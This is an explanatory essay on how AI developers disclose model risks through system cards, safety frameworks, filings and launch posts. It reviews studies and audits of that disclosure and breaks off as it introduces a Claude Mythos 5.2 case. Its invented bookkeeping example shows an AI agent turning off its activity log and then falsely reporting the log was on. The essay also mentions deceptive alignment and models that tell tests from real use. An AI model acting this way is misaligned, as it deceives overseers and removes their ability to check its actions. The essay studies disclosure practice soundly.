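# How AI companies communicate the risks of their models, and what candour would require

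## What AI companies publish about risk, and the two charges against it

The companies that train advanced AI models are also the main source of public information about the dangers of those models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and their competitors test new models before release and publish part of what they find. They check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims or uses means its developer did not intend. Legislators, customers and citizens rely mostly on these companies' accounts to decide how worried to be.

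Critics charge that public relations waters down that account, and that the technical documents, which hold most of the detail, are too long and specialised for most readers. Fortune (2026) reported that some sceptics make the opposite charge, that the companies talk up the threat to humanity to make their products seem all-powerful.

### What outsiders cannot see

What developers say about risk matters more because other people mostly cannot check a model for themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes "information asymmetries" between developers and everyone else. Developers know what data they used to train a model, what safety problems came up, and how the model did on internal evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, but they keep much of this private.

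Researchers have shown that filtering training data can keep a model from picking up dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological threats. An outsider who does not know what a developer filtered out therefore lacks much of the information needed to judge the model's safety. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons for withholding information, such as intellectual property and security. Withholding it can also hide the use of copyrighted work without a licence. A university cannot rebuild the model to find out, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If the trend holds, the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027.

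*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. An Anthropic mathematician used one such model, an unreleased version of Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Outsiders could judge from the public proof how capable the model was, but not how safe it was.

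Published research once narrowed the gap. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a commercial race in which companies merge their research teams into product teams and keep more of their findings private.

### The channels, and what a false statement costs

Developers tell the public about risk through several kinds of documents and appearances. How much a reader should trust each one depends a lot on who is speaking, to whom, and what happens to the speaker if the claims are wrong.

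| Channel | Who writes it | Who reads it | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch post: the announcement of a new model | Product and communications staff | Customers, journalists, the public | Bad press; in principle, a case for deceptive marketing |
| Executive interview or testimony | The executive, with help from communications and policy staff | The public; legislators | Embarrassment; a knowing lie to the US Congress is a crime |
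| Model card or system card | Staff who built and tested the model | Researchers, regulators, specialist journalists | Criticism from experts, if they can spot the error |
| Safety framework | Safety and policy staff, with management's approval | Regulators, researchers, other developers | The company can rewrite it; legal duties are recent |
| Risk report: an assessment of how much danger a developer's models pose | Safety staff | Much the same specialists | Criticism from experts; legal duties are recent |
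| Incident report: an account of harm or misuse that has happened | Security and safety staff | Governments, security teams, other developers | Victims or outside investigators may contradict it |
| Prospectus: the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public | Lawyers and executives | Investors and analysts | Investors can sue |

The model card is the oldest of the technical documents. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers release every model with a one- to two-page record of its intended uses, the uses to avoid, its test results and its limitations. They were reacting to commercial face-recognition systems that worked badly on darker-skinned women, a fault discovered only after the systems were in use. Their two sample cards covered a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments.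 They intended model cards for a wide readership, including policymakers and the people a model affects, who might use the card to seek a remedy.

Large developers now publish a longer form, the system card, which includes safety tests and risk ratings and can run to dozens of pages or more. The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026) gives as a good example OpenAI's card for GPT-5, in which the company reported more than 5,000 hours of adversarial testing by over 400 outside experts. That claim is specific, and it would embarrass OpenAI if it were false. But the company that makes the model also runs the tests, chooses the sections and writes the card, and it rarely submits the result to an independent audit. Mitchell and colleagues anticipated this when they wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever creates it.

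Companies also face little consequence for publishing a model card late. Google told the Biden White House that it would publish a report with every significant new model, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing any information about the model's safety tests, according to Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*.

A system card covers one model, while a safety framework is a standing policy that sets out which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve that have followed through. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that legislators have since begun to use the frameworks as a point of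 reference, which gives them more weight than voluntary policies normally have. Their weakness is that developers can change their own promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold.

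Risk reports and incident reports are less settled in form. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 is roughly an incident report. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, value it for being concrete and list some of its cases, including a domestic surveillance system in Mali that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, makes a point that applies to every technical document here, which is that none of them verifies that a model is safe. They put a company's claims on record, where other people can inspect them.

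The prospectus works differently because money depends on it directly. In the United States a company files one, on Form S-1, with the securities regulator. Its officers and directors sign it and banks underwrite the sale, as The State of AI pointed out shortly before Anthropic filed. Investors who lose money can sue over an important falsehood or omission, so the lawyers have a strong incentive to list every danger they can think of. They list them under "risk factors", a section that Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, found took up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing. Those pages include the possibility of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a phrase that Nolan (2026) highlighted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But lawyers write risk factors to set out what could cost shareholders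 money, and a person with no shares might have emphasised other harms. For example, a passage Ortutay quotes about safety measures failing to keep up with the models ends with the warning that this "could adversely affect our business".

With so many channels, one company can send very different messages on the same day. In an essay published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called modern AI "an alien mind". He wrote that the company does not fully understand it and that its main method of monitoring models is becoming less reliable. That day, OpenAI also posted on the same site that its agents now do 3.1 days of work for every day a human does. The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026) sets the two posts side by side. Whether OpenAI was frank that day depends on which post one read, so anyone making a charge against "what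 the company says" has to specify the channel.

### The two charges, stated precisely

The public-relations charge consists of two claims. The first is that developers addressing a general audience, in launch posts, interviews and testimony, describe risks in weaker terms than their own evidence or beliefs support. The second is that they do so to protect the company.

The best account of why companies might soften what they publish about risk comes from former staff. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a former OpenAI employee describing an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a text would look rather than whether it was right, and some researchers stopped starting projects they did not expect to get cleared.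 A former researcher at the company also said that the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI will be than for talking about the downsides. This testimony comes from people who have left and covers only one company. It explains how softening could happen without anyone ordering it, but does not establish that any given statement was softened.

Other critics point to a gap between what AI companies say and what they do or believe. In the *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute reports that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do not match how those companies do business or what they ask of legislators. That is a fair complaint, but it differs from the charge that companies say less than they know. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger, comes closer to that charge in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He read the prospectus closely and concluded that Anthropic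 mentions existential risk only briefly and is downplaying the danger "quite a lot". The charge also extends to individual employees. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Ishual and Bagiński start from the premise that many people who join AI companies to work on safety privately think the race is unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban.

The readability charge is that system cards, risk reports and safety frameworks contain the important findings, but in a form that most of the people affected cannot use. This can be true even if nobody meant any harm. A company accused under the first charge of softening a risk in its launch post can reply that the full result is in the system card, but that reply is much weaker if hardly anyone outside the field can follow the card.

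A reasonable answer to the readability charge is that not every document is meant for everyone. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecoms agency, lists users, regulators and outside researchers as the people companies want to inform with these cards, and those groups probably don't want the same text. Allison-Hope and Wallace add that benchmark scores that help a researcher are unlikely to mean much to an investor or a policymaker. On this view, a dense system card is a fault only when nobody explains the same findings to the other readers in terms they can understand.

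### Four ways to leave a reader ignorant with true statements

A company can leave people uninformed without publishing a false sentence. In an invented example, a developer is about to sell an AI agent that bookkeeping firms will leave running overnight. In 6 of 200 long test tasks, the agent switched off the log that records its actions, finished the job, and then reported that the log had been running the whole time. The developer could handle this finding in four ways.

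- Withholding means leaving a known risk out of what one publishes. The developer prints the results of fourteen other tests and omits this one.
- Softening means stating a known risk in weaker words than the evidence or the speaker's own belief supports. The launch post has the line: "In rare cases the agent may take unexpected steps to complete a task."
- Burying means publishing a risk where few of the people affected will find it. The developer describes all six cases, in plain English, on page 187 of the system card. The product page and the user guide have nothing about them.
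- Technical wording means stating a risk accurately in terms that only specialists understand. On the first page of the system card the developer writes: "We observed oversight-undermining behaviour in 3% of long-horizon agentic trajectories."

Each of these statements is true, and a bookkeeper would come away from any of them without knowing that the log might be off. A specialist would do better, since page 187 and the sentence about trajectories both contain the finding. If the developer withholds the test result, the specialist learns nothing either. (Redaction, the removal of material before publication, is a milder kind of withholding when the company marks the gap, because readers at least know that something is missing.)

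Candour means telling the people affected by a risk what the company knows and believes about it, including what is uncertain, in words they can follow. Here the company could do that in about three sentences: "In 6 of 200 long test tasks, the agent turned off its activity log and then said the log was on. We do not know why, or how often this will happen in your office. We recommend keeping a second log that the agent cannot reach."

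### What would count as proof

To show that a company obscures what it knows, a critic needs evidence of what the company said and of what it already knew when it said it. The statements are usually public. Evidence of knowledge is harder to get, and has to come from an internal test result, a message between colleagues, sworn testimony or a later admission. Much criticism includes only one of the two kinds of evidence. Counting reassuring words in launch posts, for example, shows what a company said but not what it knew. The frightened employees who spoke to Mills are evidence of what some staff believe, but the executives who approve public statements may believe something else.

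The omission also has to matter. Allison-Hope and Wallace apply a test from accounting to AI, under which information is material if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main users. Six missing logs in 200 tasks would be material to a bookkeeping firm, but a two-point drop on a chess puzzle benchmark would not.

The evidence a critic needs depends on how a company obscures a risk. Withholding is the hardest to prove, since proof normally requires internal company documents. Softening is sometimes visible in public, when a developer puts a blunt result in a system card and a gentler version in the launch post. To show that a risk was buried, the critic has to find out where the people affected look for information. Technical wording is the easiest to test, because the critic can ask ordinary readers what the passage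 means.

Even when a critic has both halves, there may be an innocent explanation. Developers do not fully understand their own models. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace why a model gave a particular answer, and that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so developers too could miss a dangerous ability. A company may describe a risk vaguely because its own knowledge is vague, or because its staff disagree about what a result means. And some details, such as the exact steps by which a model helped a tester with a pathogen, would be reckless to publish. A critic who cannot rule out these explanations can fairly conclude only that readers did not get the information, and must leave the reason open.

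## Studies of the language companies use about risk

Since 2025, several research teams have looked for patterns in collections of several hundred public company statements. Their studies are mainly relevant to the public-relations charge, because they record which risks companies mention, how often, and in what words.

### OpenAI's website and its research papers

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) compared what OpenAI writes for the general public with what it writes for academics. They searched for any form of the word "ethics" in 424 articles from the news and research sections of the company's website, dated December 2015 to July 2025, and in 180 research publications that OpenAI staff wrote or co-wrote. They found it in 16 of the web articles (3.8%) and 31 of the publications (17.2%), and selected 30 of those 31 publications for close reading.

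The gap is less impressive than it looks, because a research paper is usually much longer than a web post and so more likely to contain any given word at least once. Most of the papers also contain little about ethics. The word appears three times or fewer in 24 of the 30, sometimes only because the paper cites a dataset called ETHICS. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which OpenAI wrote with outside partners, uses it the most, at twelve times. On the website, the word appears most often in an announcement that OpenAI had hired a compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included it.

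Wilfley and colleagues also counted words year by year across the web articles.

| Year | "safe", "safety" | "risk" | "ethics" | "policy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 143 |
| 2018 | 30 | 11 | 0 | 83 |
| 2019 | 121 | 19 | 2 | 27 |
| 2020 | 27 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 2021 | 24 | 12 | 2 | 11 |
| 2022 | 64 | 45 | 0 | 20 |
| 2023 | 384 | 203 | 1 | 92 |
| 2024 | 687 | 386 | 7 | 122 |
| 2025 (to July) | 322 | 199 | 3 | 57 |

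These are raw totals, which would rise if OpenAI simply published more, so they don't measure how much more the average article focused on safety. Comparing words within the same year is more reliable, and in 2024 OpenAI's articles mentioned safety almost a hundred times as often as ethics.

The counts in the "policy" column can mislead because the word has more than one meaning. Most of OpenAI's 143 mentions in 2017 refer to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, rather than to government. In that field, a "policy" is the rule the system uses to pick its next action. The counts for "safety" also include names, such as Safety Gym, a software platform, in 2019 and the company's Safety and Security Committee in later years.

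The researchers also grouped phrases with similar meanings to see which topics go together. In the research papers, law and policy formed one cluster and governance another. On the website, security, reliability, governance and public engagement all clustered around "safety". A casual reader of the website could therefore see the word constantly without learning whether an article was about offensive output, software faults or mass casualties.

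Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI engages in ethics-washing. They take the term from earlier critics, such as Bietti and Green, who use it for companies that treat ethics as an asset to their reputation and not as a limit on what they do. Such a company publishes values and principles but bases its decisions on product plans and release dates. OpenAI is an odd example because it hardly uses the word "ethics". The critics answer that "safety", "trust" and "responsibility" can serve the same purpose and sound less political than talk of justice. That may be right, but then the accusation depends on whether OpenAI's conduct matched its talk of safety. Wilfley and colleagues did not examine its conduct, and they leave that comparison to future research.

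OpenAI could also reply that a website and a research paper properly serve different readers, since a customer who wants to know what a new feature does doesn't need a literature review. Wilfley and colleagues partly grant this, observing that academic readers expect at least some reference to ethics. This seems a good defence of using different vocabulary, but it would be a poor one if a paper reported that a safeguard often fails and the web post about the same product left that out. To find such omissions, a researcher would have to compare individual findings across documents about the same model. Wilfley and colleagues compared two large collections as wholes, so their figures cannot show whether a company is adapting its language to its readers or hiding bad news.

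### Who is responsible when something goes wrong

Counting words also misses how they are used, since "We have reduced the risk" and "we do not understand the risk" each add one to the count for "risk". *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) addresses this problem with critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading that examines how a text gives some people authority, makes certain arrangements seem natural, and leaves out others.

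Researchers read 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, choosing these companies because their chatbots are so widely used. They searched each company's site for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and took the top 25 results from each. The documents were 38 updates on policies and safety measures, 28 opinion or perspective pieces, and 9 help or research pages. Two of the researchers developed a set of labels using randomly chosen documents, and one of them then applied the labels to all 75. They looked first at which topics the companies raised, then at the wording, and finally compared the documents to see what was missing.

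De and colleagues found that all three companies readily discuss future responsibilities and assign them to many parties. The companies say developers should test their models, governments should write good rules, and users should avoid trusting the output too much. They say much less about accountability for harm that has already happened. Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law for AI, arguing that the wrong rules "might place unfair blame" and stifle innovation.

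The passages on governance have a similar slant. The companies describe their own committees and policies at length, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose members included its chief executive, Sam Altman. They say they welcome regulation, but of a limited kind. Anthropic wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible". Google argued that self-regulation and joint regulation work best in the great majority of cases, though it accepted that leaving the most far-reaching uses of AI to companies alone would be undemocratic.

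De and colleagues argue persuasively that this makes the companies look like the natural guardians of AI while keeping outsiders at a distance. The silence about accountability is more troubling for candour than open requests for light regulation, which readers can recognise as lobbying. A person harmed by a chatbot would learn little from these pages about who owes them anything.

The public-relations charge fits the findings on risk less well, because the companies also discussed serious and unfamiliar problems. Anthropic wrote that models had shown "a stated desire for power" and that terrorists might use AI to create bioweapons. Google discussed deceptive alignment, in which a system recognises that its aims conflict with its instructions and works around the safeguards. Google also explained misalignment without jargon, using the example of a robot barista that is told to deliver coffee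 as fast as possible and throws the cup.

OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and that it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology. De and colleagues think that such statements about uncertainty give companies leeway when things fail, and help to justify releasing models first and fixing them later. The same words could equally be an honest admission. If OpenAI had claimed to foresee every misuse, critics would rightly have called that reckless. To tell which reading is correct, one would need to know whether OpenAI's staff had foreseen an abuse that the company then described as unpredictable.

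De and colleagues excluded marketing material, including product announcements, where one would most expect a company to soften a risk. They acknowledge that their readings are interpretive and do not generalise beyond the documents in the study.

### Which risks large companies acknowledge

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied many more companies and asked only whether they publicly acknowledge AI risks. They took the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 at random from the next 900, and collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model picked out passages that seemed to acknowledge any of 24 risks, and human reviewers decided whether each company had acknowledged each one. A company could be counted as acknowledging a risk without describing any response to it.

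Even by that generous standard, 32% of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk, as did an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000 (plus or minus about eight percentage points).

These headline figures mostly describe companies that use AI, or barely use it. The sample includes gold miners and distillers, whose silence is not evidence of how candid AI developers are. Saeri and colleagues identified 13 companies in the top 100 that create general-purpose models. Those 13 acknowledged an average of 8.1 risks each, and the other 87 an average of about two. The table separates the two groups, with the figures for the 87 calculated by subtraction. The last column comes from a companion survey in which 272 specialists in AI risk estimated how likely each risk is to cause severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody takes additional precautions.

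| Risk | General-purpose developers acknowledging it (of 13) | Other companies (of 87) | Experts' estimate of severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 11 | 30 | 39% |
| Loss of privacy | 9 | 17 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 8 | 27 | 50% |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-copying | 4 | 0 | 54% |
| Misalignment | 2 | 0 | 39% |
| Competition that leads to unsafe releases | 0 | 0 | 53% |
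| Concentration of power | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The comparison between discrimination and misalignment is the most relevant to AI developers. The experts thought the two were about equally likely to do severe harm, and they held developers slightly more responsible for dealing with misalignment. Yet 85% of the developers acknowledged discrimination and only 15% acknowledged misalignment. A biased hiring tool can get its maker sued fairly quickly, and Saeri and colleagues point out that companies tend to report the risks that could cost them money and neglect those whose harms fall on the public.

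The 15% figure, however, represents only two of the 13 "developers", Alphabet and IBM, and a third would have raised it to 23%. The 13 also include Apple, Samsung, the chip maker AMD and China Mobile. The researchers judged general-purpose AI to be the company's main role in the industry only for Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are missing because they were not listed on a stock exchange when Saeri and colleagues drew the sample in December 2025.

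Saeri and colleagues also left out model cards and system cards, where much of the evidence on misalignment appears. They did include safety frameworks, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added sections on misalignment to theirs during 2025. So the 15% is a reasonable finding about large listed companies that have general-purpose models among their products, but it would be a mistake to apply it to the companies building the most advanced models.

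The zero for competition is still striking. Of all 200 companies, only the professional publisher Wolters Kluwer acknowledged that racing to release AI could make it less safe, and it was warning about other companies, "some vendors" who might cut corners to stay competitive.

### What annual reports say

As with a prospectus, a company can be sued or fined if its annual report misleads investors. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 of the annual reports that US-listed companies must file on Form 10-K, covering over 7,000 companies from 2020 to 2024. The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024.

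Much of this growth has little to do with AI developers. In 2024, 26% of all companies cited AI as a risk but did not mention it in the section that describes their business. A regional bank, for example, may cite criminals who use AI or rivals who adopt it faster as risks, even if it sells no AI products.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read the AI passages in the 2024 filings of 50 companies, including the ten largest US technology companies. The technology companies' filings averaged 17 sentences on legal risks such as new regulation, 11 on competition, and 8 on risks to society, a category that covers cyberattacks, bias and unreliable output. When these companies discussed harm to society, they often attributed it to faulty outside data or to customers who misuse a model. Meta, for example, warned that it might lack insight into or control over what third parties do with AI.

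Companies outside the technology industry were more likely to mention the technical limits of AI. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment fund, made one of the plainest admissions, writing that neither it nor the companies it invests in can fully check how AI turns inputs into outputs. Companies that buy a product have less reason to play down its faults than those that sell it, but the technology group includes Netflix and Tesla, so this is only loosely a comparison between developers and users. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also found vague, standard wording in every group, though they had no systematic way to measure it.

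Some large developers write more specifically than this. Saeri and colleagues collected a passage from Meta's next annual report in which the company says that its own efforts to develop AI models expose it to new kinds of attack. They also collected a passage from a Microsoft report on responsible AI, in which the company's testers found that a model guessed sensitive traits from people's voices in 27% of test prompts, and that an added safety instruction cut this to 0.4%.

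None of the 50 filings mentioned job losses or environmental harm caused by AI, or its dangerous capabilities. Part of the reason is that companies are required to disclose only significant risks to the company or its shares. The rules do allow companies to discuss other risks, however, and Anthropic's recent prospectus mentions existential risk. There is also some reason to suspect under-reporting, because earlier research found that companies often under-reported climate change and cybersecurity risks until regulators pressed them.

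### What the wording cannot show about knowledge

Counts and close readings show which risks a company emphasises and how it frames them, but this is only half of the evidence needed to prove the public-relations charge. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge in their own study that a company may manage a risk well without disclosing it, or disclose a risk and do nothing about it.

Readers can disagree even about whether a text acknowledges an AI risk. Saeri and colleagues had people independently judge this for a sample of 500 passages. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of human judges scored between 0.43 and 0.72. If trained readers differ that much over whether a passage acknowledges a risk, they will probably differ more over whether a company has described the risk too gently.

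Published documents can occasionally reveal something about what a company knew, when it describes a danger in one document and later omits it from another. Alphabet may be an example. In May 2024 Google published a safety framework that described a model able to acquire resources on its own and use them to run more copies of itself. Google said that such a model, if misused, could pose large and hard-to-predict risks. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no mention of dangerous capabilities in 50 filings, including Alphabet's annual report for 2024.

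Alphabet had therefore thought about the danger before it filed its annual report. This doesn't prove that it softened anything, because the framework described an ability to watch for, and the report had to cover only significant risks to the business. A critic would still need evidence that Alphabet's managers considered the danger significant for investors when they filed.

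## Audits of whether technical documents support their conclusions

A system card contains test results as well as a conclusion about risk, so an outsider can check whether the results support the conclusion. This is rarely possible with a launch post or an annual report. Some audits since 2025 have checked the cards, and others have looked at safety frameworks, where a developer is meant to say in advance which results would count as dangerous.

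### How a risk conclusion is built

A conclusion such as "low risk" depends on a chain of steps. The developer names a threat, such as someone with no training in biology using the model to make a known pathogen. It tests the model with an evaluation related to that threat, perhaps a set of questions about why a laboratory procedure failed, and compares the score with a threshold above which it would consider the model dangerous. It then judges the overall risk, taking into account its safeguards and anything else it knows.

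A developer can leave any step of its argument unstated. It may write "biological risk" without saying whether it means a novice copying a known weapon or an expert designing a new one. It may report a test without explaining how the test relates to the threat. A score of 60% means little to a reader who doesn't know how human experts scored, and without a stated threshold the reader can't tell how close the model came to it. The document may then state its judgement after several pages of numbers without explaining how the numbers support it.

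The score also depends on how well the testers draw out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. This involves giving the model suitable tools, enough time and several attempts. A high score shows that the model can do a task, but a low score may only reflect poor elicitation. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cyberattack tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's model turned out not to have dangerous abilities, but the original low scores were not good evidence of that.

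### What the 2025 evaluation reports left out

The reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published with their models in 2025 mostly gave scores and conclusions without the reasoning that connects them.

OpenAI gave its o3 model four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did so well on one that OpenAI described the test as "reaching saturation", and on the other three it matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and so fell short of its high-risk threshold. This conclusion may have been correct, since answering questions about a virus is much easier than growing one. But OpenAI did not make that argument or any other, and it did not say what result would have led it to a different conclusion.

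Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help people past the main bottlenecks in making biological weapons. It published scores from only six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern for biological weapons. It mentioned thresholds for many individual tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests determined its conclusion. It also noted several times that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but this was not very reassuring because Anthropic had said that Opus 4 might be dangerous.

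The cybersecurity sections had similar gaps. OpenAI wrote that its models could not solve professional-level hacking challenges often enough to raise concern, but its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't say what success rate would be concerning. Google DeepMind's scores were low enough to support its conclusion, but it also didn't say what results would have changed that conclusion.

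A specialist who read the reports in full often could not work out why the company thought the model was safe. These findings do not show that anyone at these companies believed a model was dangerous and said otherwise.

Anthropic, at least, has since given readers an argument they can dispute, which was often missing in 2025. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 separates two biological and chemical threats, help with known weapons and help with new ones. Anthropic treats the model as capable of the first but not the second, because Opus 5.5 still had several weaknesses that had kept an earlier model below the higher threshold. Anthropic argues that these weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts.

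### Whether safety frameworks set clear thresholds

A safety framework could supply the missing threshold, because the developer writes it before seeing the scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve frameworks in December 2025. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on each criterion.

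| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The overall percentages deserve some caution. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, had helped write the standard they used, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also scored written commitments, so a company's practice could be better or worse than its score.

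All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as drastic as pausing development. If a company promises only to consider a step, outsiders can hardly tell whether it kept the promise. Several companies also measured their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry.

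*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviews frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and reaches the harsher conclusion that the companies "systematically communicate in ways that hide the hard problems". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about superintelligence, published the paper in a series that gives the authors' views rather than the institute's.

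Their best evidence comes from adding words that the companies left out. They insert "we believe" into Anthropic's statement that a set of safeguards "is appropriate for all of our current models", and "we assess to" into Google DeepMind's description of its approach to models that "pose risks of severe harm". The difference matters when a test misses a dangerous ability, because the model is then dangerous without anyone having assessed it as dangerous. A framework that treats being dangerous and being assessed as dangerous as the same thing has no plan for that case.

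Collman and colleagues also object that none of the frameworks includes any probabilities, while NASA often publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop. A developer could reply that there are no decades of AI disasters to base estimates on. Collman and colleagues answer that a company that thinks the remaining risk is small enough to accept should give a number for it, even if that number is a guess, and update it as it learns more.

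But "hide" seems too strong for some of their examples. Anthropic's framework left out the danger of highly persuasive models, which is a serious gap, but the company disclosed the omission and explained that it did not yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues also believe that superintelligence built with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster, so probably no framework for continuing development would satisfy them.

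In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined a single framework, OpenAI's April 2025 policy, in much more detail. They asked how strongly each provision pushes someone to act. A provision might demand an action, request it, encourage it or merely allow it. They then compared the policy's priorities with a standard list of 24 categories of AI risk. The policy requested systematic evaluations in only three categories, covering biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and demanded them in none.

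The finding of zero demands is partly a product of the method. In this scheme, a "demand" is something people cannot work around, and Coggins and colleagues note that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". No voluntary policy could demand anything by that standard. The count of three out of 24 risks is also less damning than it seems, because OpenAI wrote the framework for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and the list of 24 includes toxic content and unequal performance across groups.

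The finding about who makes the final decision is harder to dismiss. The framework let OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designated, appoint the safety advisory group, reject its recommendations, or decide without it. A board committee was to oversee these decisions. So even when OpenAI had a clear threat, a good test and a firm threshold, one executive could overrule the advisory group.

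The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers company conduct as well as documents. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the index's seven reviewers graded companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades are based mainly on public information, plus a survey that five of the nine companies completed. None of the three companies that failed responded to the survey, which may have affected their grades.

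Axios also points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained that the index penalises companies that let customers download a model and add their own safety controls. A company-wide letter grade is weak evidence of whether any particular document supports its conclusion. The index's finding about weakened pause pledges is more relevant, because a threshold matters much less if nothing has to happen when a model crosses it.

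### Half a million model cards

Large developers at least document their models' risks, which most people who publish models do not do. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where companies, researchers and hobbyists share models. They searched the cards for sections on risks, limitations, bias and similar topics, and used a language model to extract each risk.

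Only 64,116 cards, or 14%, had such a section. About 85% of those sections contained no real information about risk, usually because the uploader had left the website's template unfilled. The remaining 9,668 cards made up about 2% of the total, and many contained text copied from other cards. After removing the duplicates, Rao and colleagues had 2,863 distinct risks.

The uploaders mostly wrote about technical problems such as bias. They wrote little about fraud and manipulation, which are common in records of actual harm from AI. Academic researchers also neglected these risks, so the uploaders seem more likely to have overlooked them than to have hidden them.

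These figures suggest that a standard form achieves little when nobody checks the answers. They are from July 2024 and mostly describe small projects, many of which pose little danger, so they are not evidence about the candour of OpenAI or Google.

### Four accounts of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and rated the high-stakes risk from misalignment as low. Claude Fable 5.2, released the same day, is the same model with stricter safeguards for general use. People could learn about the rating from the launch post, the press or the system card. Three weeks after the release, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a finding relevant to the rating.

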